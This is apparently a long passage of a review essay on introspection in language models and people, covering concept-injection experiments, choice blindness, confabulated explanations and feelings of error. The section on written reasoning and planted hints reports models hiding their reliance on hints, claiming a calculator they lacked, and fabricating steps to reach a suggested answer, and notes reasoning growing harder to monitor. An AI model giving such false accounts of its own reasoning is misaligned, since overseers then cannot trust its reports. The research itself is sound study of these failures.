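Questions in the same format as the experiment gave more troubling results. The researchers told Qwen that on half of the trials they would give it the sensation of having hands, and asked whether it could feel them. With a strong injection at layer 30, Qwen said yes 29% of the time. At the same setting, it said yes 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Without an injection, it always answered the cow question correctly.

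Qwen answered that it detected an injected thought more often than this, on roughly 30% to 60% of trials at similar settings. A tendency to agree with anything in this format therefore can't explain all of the apparent detections, but it could explain a good share of them.

The researchers also showed Qwen a transcript in which someone asks another model whether it detects an injected thought. Qwen had no evidence about the other model. Yet when the researchers injected a concept into Qwen as it read, Qwen said at many layers that the other model had received an injection about as often as it said so of itself. A signal that indicates only that something is unusual, and not where, could produce this pattern. Similarly, the manager takes her unease to be about the memo.

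At some early layers, Qwen made far more claims about itself than about the other model. Lederman and Mahowald at first took this as evidence that it had direct access to its own state. They lost confidence when a long transcript about Qwen itself produced equally few claims, which suggests that prompt length had caused the difference. With a short prompt about another model, the gap was smaller but often still there.

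### Alarms that default to "no"

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the parts of a model that produce these answers. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 62 layers, and 500 concepts. To make its activity easier to read, they used transcoders, which are separate networks that break a layer's computation into many features, each active for a recognizable kind of text. They describe the following process:

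1. The injection activates features called evidence carriers in the next few layers. There are hundreds of thousands of them, each sensitive to disturbances in a particular direction. Injecting "granite", for example, activates features for geological terms.
2. The evidence carriers suppress "gate" features in later layers. The gates are most active when nobody has injected anything, and they promote the answer "No".
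3. Once something has suppressed the gates, the model can answer "Yes".

The researchers tested this by intervening at each stage. Resetting the gates to their no-injection values cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. To measure naming separately, they wrote the start of the answer themselves, up to "The thought is about", and let the model finish it. Resetting the gates then reduced correct naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Resetting the evidence carriers instead roughly doubled the main gate's activity.

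This circuit loses information in much the same way as the conflict formula. Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but they all act on the same set of gates, so one cannot tell from a suppressed gate what suppressed it. Information about the concept remains elsewhere in the network, and the model names the concept using mostly separate, later parts of the network.

Macar and colleagues also considered whether some concept vectors trigger detection simply because they point in a direction that makes the model say yes. If there were only one such direction, a vector and its opposite could not both trigger detection. They took pairs of easily detected concepts and injected the difference between the two vectors, then the opposite of that difference. In 23.3% of pairs, both triggered detection. A single direction that makes the model say yes may contribute, but it can't fully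 explain detection.

The default "no" comes from later training. Before Gemma learned to act as an assistant, it claimed to detect a thought on about 40% of trials, whether or not researchers had injected one. Another model, OLMo, could tell trials with an injection from trials without one only after developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. Training may also make models too reluctant to say yes. When the researchers removed the activity pattern behind Gemma's refusals, it detected 63.8% of injections at a given strength instead of 10.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. In the middle layers of the models Lederman and Mahowald studied, the odds of "yes" were often 10 to 1,000 times higher with an injection than without, even on trials that ended in "no". A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that it registered nothing.

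### Noticing a change and finding its place

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) distinguished detecting a disturbance from locating it. They showed three smaller models ten numbered words and injected a concept into the activations at one of the words, or at none. The model had to answer with a number or "none". The researchers scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not infer the answer from its own earlier words.

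On average, the models found the right position on 44% to 66% of trials, compared with 10% for guessing. They correctly answered "none" on 63% to 89% of trials without an injection, so false alarms were much more common than in the other experiments.

The researchers then looked at attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. In each model they found 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers that influence whether the model reports a position, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer that influence which position it reports. To test this, they took a run without an injection and copied in the gate heads' output from a run with an injection at one position and the router heads' output from a run with an injection at another. The models named the position from the router heads' run on 38% to 40% of trials and the position from the gate heads' run on 3%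 to 5%.

When the researchers reset the gate heads to their uninjected values, the models usually answered "none", even if the router heads still carried the location. The manager is in the opposite position, sensing that something is wrong without knowing where.

### The generic anomaly objection

A model that can tell only that its state is unusual will still do well in Lindsey's experiment, because its state is unusual on exactly the trials with an injection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, therefore added a third kind of trial, called "gaslight". In these trials they injected nothing. Instead, they preceded the question with a passage telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept and had to bring it up in every reply.

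Gemma 3 27B, limited to saying whether or not it had received an injected thought, said yes on 10.9% of trials with an injection and on 48.5% of gaslight trials. It made no false alarms on ordinary trials. Llama 3.1 70B also called many gaslight trials injections. The researchers then gave the models a third option, "prompt manipulation". Llama's answers to one version of this question were as follows:

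| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Thought injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Added the gaslight passage | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

After an injection, Llama often reported that something had happened, but it was almost equally likely to call it a thought injection or a prompt manipulation. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models' reports track irregularities in general, not specifically changes to their activations.

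This is a fair reading of the table, but the test offered only two options, so a model that detected a push toward a concept had no accurate way to report it. Most of these models did best with settings in very early layers, whereas Claude did best about two thirds of the way through its layers, so the experiments may not have tested the same process. Singh and colleagues conclude only that success on the two-option test does not show introspection, not that models lack it.

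Zou and colleagues found evidence against a detector that responds to any disturbance at all. When they injected random directions of the same size as their concept vectors, the models reported a position no more often than with no injection. But the comparison favored concepts, because the researchers had chosen the layer and strength that worked best for concepts and had kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best.

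In another experiment, a model did detect random directions. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, asked a version of OLMo which of nine sentences they had altered with an injection, and it was right 89.6% of the time. Half of the injections were random directions and half were concepts. Even if the model located every concept, it must have located at least 79% of the random directions to reach that average. The range of disturbances a model can detect evidently depends on the model and the setup.

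A smoke detector may respond to some kinds of smoke more readily than others, yet its beep doesn't indicate which kind is in the air. Similarly, Gemma detected injections of "trees" on 97% of trials and of "monuments" on none, so its detection is sensitive to content. This is compatible with Lederman and Mahowald's claim that detecting an injection does not reveal its content to the model.

### An easy mark to read

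Rubin and colleagues raise a different doubt, that localization may require very little self-knowledge. They trained a probe to identify the altered sentence from the model's activations, and compared the probe's answers with the model's own at different stages of training. The injection, applied at the first layer, was four times as large as a typical activation.

After OLMo had trained on 8.4 billion tokens, a small part of its training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model was right 11.1% of the time, which is exactly chance. By the end of basic training, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. Even before training, when the network's connections were random, the probe was right 37.2% of the time. The injection therefore leaves a mark that spreads through the network because of how the network is built. To succeed, the model only has to learn to read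 this one conspicuous mark, which need not involve any wider ability to inspect its own computation.

The results depend heavily on which layer receives the injection. With the injection at layer 6 instead of the first layer, the finished model was right only 37.7% of the time, compared with 83.1% for the probe. The comparison somewhat favors the probe, which learned from 288 labeled examples while the model had none. A probe can also show that information is present without showing that the model uses it.

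The early stage of training is still a clear example of a model containing information that it does not report. In the card game and the brain recordings, researchers could rarely be sure whether a person lacked a piece of information or merely failed to report it. Here they know that OLMo's activations contained the location even though its answers did not reflect it.

### Whether detecting an anomaly is introspection

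Kammerer and Frankish define introspection broadly enough that a signal of "something is unusual" could count if it leads a model to say yes. Lindsey accepts that a model may recognize only one property of its state, such as being out of place in the context. Zou and colleagues regard anomaly detection as a possible first stage of introspection rather than a rival explanation.

Singh and colleagues use a stronger notion, which requires the system to have a representation that is about another of its states. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. Its reports would be accurate and would depend on the internal state, but the rule would not be monitoring that state as such. They would be more impressed by a signal that responded to many kinds of abnormal processing, that the model also used for other purposes, such as hedging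 its answers, and that tracked the injection itself rather than a side effect such as unusually large activations.

The dispute is partly about how to use the word, but the experiments do show that a model can have privileged access to the fact that something has changed. The text is the same with and without an injection, so someone who reads only the text can only guess whether there was one. A model that says yes only after injections would therefore pass the test Nisbett and Wilson proposed for people. Its access to what has changed is much poorer. Anyone who knew Qwen's habits could have predicted three quarters of its wrong answers without knowing what the researchers had injected.

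### How an injection differs from a contradiction

An injected concept is added from outside, is often several times larger than the activity around it, and the prompt has usually told the model to expect one. Claims 3 and 7, by contrast, are each ordinary, and so is the brain activity of someone reading either one. They conflict because of how they relate to each other and to an assumption about start dates, so a detector of unusual activity might not respond to the conflict. Identifying the problem is also harder, because the manager has to say how two claims conflict, while the models only had to name a word.

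Two results suggest that the ability does not carry over easily to ordinary conditions. When Lindsey left out the explanation and just asked Claude whether it was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injected concept. Zou and colleagues replaced one of the ten words in the visible text with an unrelated word, without an injection, and their models identified its position in at most 11% of trials. But the instructions asked only about injections, so "none" was the right answer, and the test does not show whether the models registered that a word was out of place.

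Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to a natural mismatch. He asked Claude what word came to mind when it read a certain sentence, then wrote the reply himself, using an unrelated word such as "bread". When Lindsey then asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude usually said it was an accident. But if he had injected "bread" into its activations before the reply, while it was reading the sentence, Claude more often said that it had meant the word. Injecting a different word, or injecting "bread" after the reply, did not have this effect.

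Claude therefore seems to have compared the word in its reply with what it had been prepared to say. Charles and colleagues proposed that people similarly compare their intended and actual key presses. Without an injection, the mismatch comes from the text alone, so this kind of detection does not depend on anything being added to the activations. It worked best at an earlier layer than the detection of injected thoughts, which suggests that the two rely on different mechanisms.

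This is still a mismatch between an intention and an output, not between two claims in a memo. Claude's explanations were also no more reliable than its guesses about injected words. In both of Lindsey's examples, once the injection had led Claude to accept the word as its own, Claude made up a reason for thinking of it. For "bread", it then found this reason too strange and took it back.

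## Explanations that do not match the process they explain

When Claude accepted "bread" as its own word and made up a reason for having thought of it, its answer resembled what psychologists call confabulation. A confabulation is a sincere explanation of one's own judgment or behavior that does not come from whatever caused that judgment or behavior. It can still turn out to be true, because the definition concerns only where the explanation comes from.

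Suppose the manager's unease came from the writer's record of careless memos, and she found the clash between claims 3 and 7 only afterward. If she sincerely tells her colleague that "August" made her think back to "June", she is confabulating. If she knows that she distrusts the writer and says it anyway, to seem impartial, she is lying. If she says "It was probably the dates, but I don't remember", she is guessing, and her colleague knows it. If the dates did cause her unease, "It was the dates" is an honest simplification, because it leaves out the assumption about start dates but still includes part of the real cause.

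It is unclear whether a language model can be sincere, so researchers who study models usually ask questions that don't depend on sincerity. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) counts a model's report as introspection only if it is accurate and grounded, the first two of Lindsey's criteria.

### Reasons for a choice nobody made

In most of the experiments that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed, nobody could tell which people had explained themselves wrongly. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) used a card trick to find out. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. For some pairs, the experimenter then laid the photographs face down, slid the chosen one across the table and asked the participant to pick it up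 and explain the choice.

For three of the pairs, the experimenter had hidden a second card showing the other face behind each photograph. He slid the hidden card across to the participant and covered the original with his sleeve, so the participant was now holding a picture of the woman he or she had just rejected.

After the researchers excluded two people who saw how the trick worked, 354 swaps remained. Participants noticed 46 of these (13%) at the time, and at most 26% when the researchers included every swap identified in an interview afterward. People noticed more swaps when they could look for as long as they liked, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. Of those who noticed nothing, 84% said they would have noticed such a swap. Johansson and colleagues call the effect choice blindness.

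Some participants gave reasons that could not have led to their choice. Someone who had chosen a blonde woman might say he chose her for her dark hair. Others gave a reason that fitted only the original choice, such as a smile, while holding a picture of a woman with a solemn expression. Others gave reasons that could apply to either face, such as that she looked nice.

Raters who did not know which reports followed a swap scored them all for emotion, detail and certainty, and found no difference between those that did and those that didn't. Participants questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but in only 5% of those reports. Johansson and colleagues mention a radical reading of this result, in which confabulation is normal and truthful reports are what need proof.

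The evidence doesn't support going that far. The reports averaged 33 characters without a swap and 38 with one, about the length of "She has a nice smile and kind eyes". A remembered reason and an invented one could easily look alike at that length. But the results do show that a listener can't identify a confabulation by its confidence or detail, at least in remarks this short.

### Memory and trust in the experimenter

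Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, present choice blindness as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work. But a participant can fail to notice that the photographs were swapped for reasons that have little to do with introspection. To notice, she has to take in the face she chose, remember it for about two seconds, and compare it with the one in her hand. She then has to trust her memory over the photograph, even though experimenters do not normally switch cards, and be willing to report the swap.

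Johansson and colleagues discuss several of these possibilities. They argue that people would be making decisions in a strange way if they failed to take in the features they were choosing by, or forgot their choice within seconds. Such failures would be a problem for theories of choice, but that doesn't show that participants remembered the face. The researchers say that the experiment supports no conclusion about the mechanism.

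The researchers have some evidence against the simplest versions of the objection. In an earlier computer version of the experiment, eye tracking showed that people looked at the faces both before and after choosing, yet they still missed most of the swaps. The same group later secretly switched samples of food and drink that people had tasted or smelled. Even when the flavors were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, people noticed no more than half of the switches, so the effect is not limited to strangers' faces.

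As for politeness, Johansson told the British Psychological Society that the interviews afterward ruled out the possibility that people were afraid to speak up. The interviewers asked increasingly direct questions, then described the trick and let anyone who had suspected something sort through the photographs. This would reveal most of what people were holding back, but not a moment's doubt that a participant had dismissed because the photograph seemed to settle the matter.

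What people reported in the interviews also depended on the question. If the researchers had stopped after asking whether anything seemed odd, they would have recorded only one swap that someone had noticed but not mentioned at the time. The researchers also say that most people would have spotted the swaps immediately if they had been asked to look for them. They chose not to meet the sensitivity criterion because they wanted to know what people notice when they have no reason to be suspicious.

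Forgetting explains why people miss the swap, but it does not make their explanations true. Someone who has forgotten which woman he chose, and who cites the dark hair of the woman he rejected, is still giving a reason that played no part in his choice. However, the experimenter misled him about whom he chose, whereas the shoppers who praised the knit of their stockings knew which pair they had chosen. The experiment therefore shows that people readily invent reasons when they are misled about their choice, but not how often they do so when they know what they chose.

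### How a model adds 36 and 59

For language models, researchers can sometimes compare an explanation with a partial map of the computation. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. They broke its activity into features, as Macar and colleagues later did with Gemma, and mapped which features influenced which others. The model used two routes at once:

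1. One route estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92.
2. The other route finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature that works like an entry in a memorized addition table, and this activates a feature for sums ending in 5.
3. The two results combine. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95.

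The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to make 9, which is the method schools teach. The researchers also mapped the computation for this version of the question and found the same two routes.

The explanation is partly right, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9. It might pass for a simplification if it included only that step. But it also describes carrying a 1 and adding the tens, whereas the map shows a rough estimate. The map is incomplete, so it doesn't rule out that the model also carried the 1 in a way the researchers could not see.

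Other evidence suggests that the features on the map do affect the answer. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 is also active when the model predicts the year in a citation to volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960, where the year is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding a 9 and a 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

The researchers attribute the mismatch to how the model learned. Training adjusted its connections until its answers to addition problems were right, but it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written. Nothing forced its explanation to match its method. The result resembles what Nisbett and Wilson found, because anyone who had been to school could have given the same explanation without knowing anything about Claude.

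### Written reasoning and planted hints

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so this text, unlike Claude's account of its addition, can help to produce the answer. The Anthropic researchers found that it sometimes does. In a problem that required the square root of 0.64, the model worked out the square root of 64, as its written steps implied.

In another problem, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but it cannot calculate that cosine directly. In one version, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have, and it seems to have guessed. In another version, the prompt said a person had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The model then worked backward. Since 4 divided by 5 is 0.8, it wrote 0.8 as the cosine and multiplied it by 5 to get 4. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the model's steps led to that one instead.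 In the square-root problem, it still found that the square root of 64 is 8, whatever answer they suggested.

Planted-hint tests extend this idea to many questions. Researchers ask a model each question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that in the best-known test, by Chen and colleagues (2025), reasoning models mentioned their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time.

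As with the students who named Tide, a change across many questions does not show what caused any one answer. Suppose a model chooses B 10% of the time without a hint and 60% of the time with one. About a sixth of its B answers with the hint would have been B anyway, so a candid model could leave the hint out of its explanations for those. It should still mention the hint in the other five sixths, or 83%. If a model mentions the hint less than 20% of the time, that rate is much too low to explain this way.

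A model that fails to mention a hint is also not quite confabulating, because nobody has asked it what influenced its answer, just as nobody asked the people thinking aloud about base rates. But if its written steps present the answer as the result of a calculation, as in the cosine problem, they give a false account of where the answer came from.

In a recent follow-up, *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether it would use a hint. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes predicted this as well as another language model that read all of the reasoning. Probes that read the activations after the reasoning did better than that language model. The models therefore contained information about their use of the hint that a reader could not get from their text. Like OLMo early in its training, they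 may have been unable to report it.

Researchers can also test written reasoning by changing it. If a model reaches the same answer whatever the written steps contain, those steps did not produce the answer. Lanham and colleagues (2023) removed steps or made the model answer early to see whether it needed the reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* inserts errors into the reasoning to check whether the model follows them, and finds that the effect of the text depends on how hard the task is.

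The problem may grow as models improve, because they can do more without writing anything down. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. He adds that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

### Training models to report their own weights

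If models give poor explanations because they learned them from human writing, training them on accurate reports about themselves might help. To do this, researchers need to know what an accurate report would be. Plunkett and colleagues (2025) solved this problem by giving two models preferences that no one had written about. They trained the models to choose between options on behalf of invented characters, using a random set of weights for each character. For example, a character might care a lot about how noisy a washing machine is and only a little about its price. The training examples showed which option to choose but never stated the weights.

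The researchers then asked the models, in a separate conversation, how heavily they had weighted each attribute. The models could not look back at their choices and infer the answer. Singh and colleagues give the following results:

| What the researchers compared | Correlation in the two models |
|---|---|
| Guesses by models without the training, compared with the trained models' weights | 0.10 and −0.01 |
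| Reports after training on choices only | 0.54 and 0.50 |
| Reports after further training on accurate reports, for new kinds of choice | 0.74 and 0.75 |
| Reports of weights the models already had, before training on reports | 0.46 and 0.40 |
| The same, after training on reports | 0.71 and 0.70 |

The untrained models' guesses show that a model could not get the answers from common sense. The last two rows matter most for whether self-report can improve in general, because they concern preferences that the researchers had not instilled in the models, in areas that none of the training covered.

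These reports could still be accurate without being grounded. While learning to choose quiet washing machines, a model might also have stored the fact that this character likes quiet. It could later retrieve that fact without using whatever produces its choices. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* calls this problem causal bypassing, in which an intervention such as training affects the report by a route that does not pass through the state the report describes. Stored facts may be correct in familiar situations and fail in new ones, since training cannot provide a fact for every context.

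To look for signs of a shared cause, Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models, using 100 characters with five attributes each and no training in reporting. The largest model learned to choose well long before it could accurately report how it was choosing. In a copy saved earlier in training, the correlation between its choices and the intended weights was 0.82, but its reports correlated only 0.25 with the weights behind its choices. In a later copy, these figures were 0.92 and 0.83.

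The later copy seems to have stored the preferences in earlier layers than the first copy did. When the researchers removed the new training from the network layer by layer, the later copy depended on layers five or six places earlier. They suggest that the machinery for putting things into words can use a preference only if the preference is available early enough. To test this, they took a medium-sized model that had failed to report accurately and trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. Its reports became markedly more accurate.

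They then tried to tell accurate reporters from inaccurate ones without reading the reports. They trained 32 pairs of small add-ons, with one add-on in each pair on top of the earlier copy and the other on top of the later copy. For each add-on, they estimated how much each part contributed to choosing and to reporting. They compared the two sets of contributions with a measure that equals 1 if the same parts matter in the same proportions and 0 if there is no relation. The average was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others.

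We would expect this if accurate reports and choices draw on the same stored preferences. But every accurate reporter was built on the later copy and every inaccurate one on the earlier copy, so the 64 add-ons effectively compare just two models. The difference might come from something else that changed during training. Even 0.34 is far from a complete match.

### Accurate reports that rest on the wrong signal

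A report can also depend on something inside the model that merely accompanies the state it describes. Someone who skips breakfast and says she is hungry whenever the clock shows noon will usually be right, even though she is going by the clock. One could test this by giving her a large breakfast or changing the clock, to see whether her reports follow her hunger or the time shown.

Tang and colleagues (2026) also found this in language models. According to Rubin and colleagues' summary, models' accurate reports of an internal signal can rely on correlated information instead of the signal itself, and training on interventions reduces this dependence. To see why it might, suppose a model has to report how active one of its features is, and the feature is usually active in texts about money. The model can do well by relying on the topic alone. If researchers set the feature's activity at random,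 the topic no longer predicts the right answer, and a model that still relies on it will get many examples wrong.

Other researchers change a model's behavior instead of a momentary signal. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues train many copies of a model to behave in known ways, such as playing down medical problems. They then use these copies as examples to train an add-on that gets a model to describe what it has learned. This makes accurate examples much easier to collect, but a model can describe a standing habit from stored knowledge.

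*Introspective Coupling*, by Guo, Ruis and colleagues, gives evidence that training a model on explanations can teach it more than how to imitate the examples. They trained models to explain the predictions of other, similar models. The trained models' explanations often fitted their own current behavior better than that of the models they were supposed to explain, which imitation alone would not produce. This happened only while the example explanations stayed close enough to the trained models' own behavior.

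Training of this kind may also help models recognize when planted hints influence their answers. In one project, researchers trained models to predict whether a specific edit to a prompt would change their behavior. The models also became better at predicting whether a hint had influenced their answers, on data not used in the training.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* warns that methods for strengthening introspection could make a model's reports more convincing but still unfaithful. For example, if training rewards explanations for seeming right, it will reward a model for describing the schoolbook method of adding 36 and 59, even if the model used a different method.

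### Translating the activity into words

Researchers can translate a model's activations into text instead of asking the model. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together to do this. One turns a list of activations into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. If the description leaves out something important, the rebuilt activations should differ from the originals.

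This requirement ties the text to the model's internal state more closely than an ordinary explanation, which only has to satisfy a reader. The text may still be false as a reader would understand it, because two models trained together might come to use a phrase as a code for a pattern of activity it doesn't describe. In the December update, Lindsey writes that translating activity into text is proving workable and that Anthropic already uses such tools for monitoring, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

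### Changing the process and watching the report

The same test applies to a translation tool, a trained model and a person explaining a choice. The report should change to match when someone changes only the process, and stay the same when someone changes everything else, such as the text or the apparent outcome.

Choice blindness is a failure of the second kind. Participants had already chosen when the experimenter swapped the photographs, yet many of the reasons they gave fit the photograph they were handed after the swap. Gemma failed in the same way when a passage of text led it to report an injection that had not happened. By contrast, when Zou and colleagues copied in a signal for a different position and kept the text the same, the models often named that position, so their reports depended at least partly on the signal.

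A change in a model's report does not show that the model is describing its own process if the intervention could have produced the change directly. Injecting "bread" may just push a model to write "bread", which is a causal bypass. Better evidence would come from an intervention that changes how the model works on a task, if the model then describes the difference in words the intervention did not supply. Researchers could try this with the addition problem by suppressing the rough estimate, or by training a model that does carry the 1. If the models gave the schoolbook explanation in every case, it would be accurate for the one that carries the 1, but it would not be based on how any of them did the addition.

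Researchers can rarely change a person's thoughts directly, but they could combine the manager's memo with the card trick. They would tell readers that the writer is careless, give them a version of the memo in which claim 3 does not mention June, and keep the readers who feel uneasy. They would then hand these readers the original memo as if it were the one they had read, point out the clash, and ask what had caused the unease. A reader who answers that "August" made her think back to "June" cannot be remembering this, because the version she read did not contain "June". If these readers gave that answer as often as people who had read the original all along, the manager's colleague would learn nothing about what had made her uneasy from hearing her give the same answer.

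## What a feeling that something is wrong is worth as evidence

The manager's colleague has little reason to trust her account of how she noticed the problem, but he shouldn't ignore her unease for that reason, because she can be right that a memo contains a mistake even if she is wrong about what made her think so. To decide how seriously to take the feeling, he needs to know how often she has it when a memo contains a mistake (the hit rate) and how often she has it when there is none (the false-alarm rate).

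### Hits, false alarms and how common flaws are

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 10% of the arguments a person reads are flawed, and that she feels something is wrong with 60% of the flawed ones and 20% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 arguments:

| | Feels that something is wrong | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Sound | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

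Suppose someone reads 1,000 arguments, 100 of them flawed, and feels that something is wrong with 60 of the flawed ones and 180 of the sound ones. When she has the feeling, the chance that the argument is flawed rises from 10% to 25% (60 in 240). When she doesn't, it falls to about 5% (40 in 760). She is three times as likely to have the feeling about a flawed argument as about a sound one, but three quarters of her alarms are false because most of the arguments are sound.

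Suppose she always names a cause, and correctly names the flaw in half of the true alarms. The chance that there is a flaw and she has named it correctly is 30 in 240, or 12.5%. This can never exceed the 25% chance that there is a flaw, because she can't correctly name a flaw that doesn't exist. So her alarm can deserve more trust than her explanation of it.

Her feeling is therefore still evidence of a flaw even if her explanation turns out to be wrong. If her colleague checks the cause she named and finds nothing wrong there, he can rule out the 30 cases in which she was right about the cause. That leaves 30 flawed arguments among 210, so the chance of a flaw is about 14%, which is still higher than before she felt anything.

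The calculation assumes that the feeling is new information. If the colleague has already lowered his opinion of the memo because it is sloppily written, and the sloppy writing is also what made her uneasy, he would be counting the same evidence twice.

### How accurate feelings of error are

*Oops, scratch that! Monitoring one's own errors during mental calculation* (Fernandez Cruz, Arango-Muñoz and Volz, 2016) provides enough data to estimate real rates. Participants saw three numbers, such as 7, 16 and 25, and had 2.5 seconds to say whether the middle one was exactly halfway between the others. They then had two seconds to answer "Do you feel that you have committed an error?" If they said no, they rated their confidence from 1 to 6.

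The 28 people in the analysis got 74% of their answers right and reported a feeling of error after 21% of them. The researchers scored the feeling by taking the number of answers on which it matched the result, subtracting the number on which it did not, and dividing by the total. The average score was 0.74 out of a possible 1. This is less impressive than it looks, because someone who never reported an error would match the result on every right answer and score 0.48.

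A score of 0.74 means that the feeling matched the result on 87% of answers. Out of 100 answers, 26 were wrong, people felt an error after 21, and the feeling and the result disagreed on 13. These totals imply that about 17 of the feelings followed wrong answers and 4 followed right ones, for a hit rate of about 65% and a false-alarm rate of about 5%. Another figure in the paper supports the false-alarm rate. When the middle number was not halfway, participants reported an error after an average of 3.2 of their roughly 60 correct answers, which is also about 5%.

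In this experiment, 26% of answers were wrong. The share was about 80% among answers that came with a feeling of error and about 11% among the rest. The same feeling would be much less likely to be right in someone who rarely makes mistakes. If only 1% of her answers were wrong, an answer that came with the feeling would have just an 11% chance of being wrong.

Participants also sensed more than their yes-or-no answers showed. When they reported no feeling of error, their average confidence was 5.1 if they were right and 3.4 if they were wrong. If they had reported every faint doubt, they would presumably have caught more errors but also raised more false alarms.

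Some of the false alarms came from difficulty. Participants reported more errors when the middle number was wrong but close to the true midpoint, even when their answers were right. Others may come from surface matching, when a sound conclusion does not look like its premises.

The manager's feeling is probably less reliable than these rates suggest. The participants were judging their own hurried arithmetic, and some may have finished the calculation just after pressing the key and so known exactly what was wrong. The researchers also asked about errors after every answer, whereas nobody prompted the manager.

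*Feelings of error in reasoning* (Gangemi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Mancini, 2014) reported two studies of the bat-and-ball problem, using a stamp and an envelope because few Italians know baseball. Students also solved an easy version without the trick, in which a magazine and a banana cost €2.90 together and the magazine costs €2. After each problem, they filled in a questionnaire that described an unpleasant sensation of not doing the task as they should and asked how strongly they had felt it. They wrote their own answers to the problems in the first study and chose between two answers in the second.

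| | Wrote an answer | Chose an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 145 | 148 |
| Right on the tricky problem | 30% | 34% |
| Feeling of error (0 to 24) if wrong on the tricky problem | 16.5 | 14.2 |
| Feeling of error if right on the tricky problem | 8.8 | 11.3 |
| Feeling of error on the easy problem | About 2 | About 1 |

If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen student who was wrong would score higher than one who was right about 88% of the time in the first study but only about 66% of the time in the second. Chance would give 50% in both. Much of the feeling was a response to the problem rather than the error. In the second study, students who were wrong scored about 13 points higher on the tricky problem than on the easy one, but students who were right also scored about 10 points higher.

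The scores are also surprisingly high for a problem on which people are usually confident of the wrong answer. The questionnaire describes the sensation before asking about it, and Gangemi and colleagues acknowledge that students may have reported feelings the questions suggested. They also note that studies asking people how *right* an answer feels have found little relation to accuracy. Fernandez Cruz and colleagues suspect that the wording matters, because a question about rightness may lead people to overlook their mistakes. If so, the accuracy of such a feeling depends partly on the question asked. The greater curiosity people show about their confident mistakes also suggests that a confidence rating alone can miss some of their doubt.

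### Whether a seeming is a reason in itself

The manager has never measured her hit rate, but the philosopher Michael Huemer would say that she still has a reason to doubt the memo. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Conservatism*, he sets out the theory of that name, which he defends. According to this theory, if something seems true to a person and she has no grounds for doubting it, she thereby has at least some justification for believing it.

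A seeming differs from a belief, since a stick half under water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight. Huemer calls grounds for doubting an appearance "defeaters". Some indicate that the appearance is false, as when the stick feels straight to the touch. Others indicate that it is unreliable, as when a person learns that a red light is shining on an object that looks red. On this view, if the memo seems wrong to the manager, she has some reason to think it is, even if she can't say why.

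Huemer (2007), in *Compassionate phenomenal conservatism*, argues that it is self-defeating to deny that how things seem can justify a belief. On his view, every belief that might plausibly be justified rests in the end on how things seem. That includes the critic's belief that seemings justify nothing, so if the critic is right, that belief is unjustified. But the philosopher Laurence BonJour points out that a critic can accept some seemings and reject others, for example by trusting perception and memory but giving no weight to a vague unease.

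Silva (2022), in *Epistemic Emotions Justified*, notes that philosophers have almost entirely ignored whether feelings such as doubt can justify theoretical beliefs, though many think emotions can justify beliefs about value. Silva quotes one account in which these feelings reveal standards that people trust but cannot necessarily put into words. That would fit Hadamard, who caught his slips in calculation because the result did not look right.

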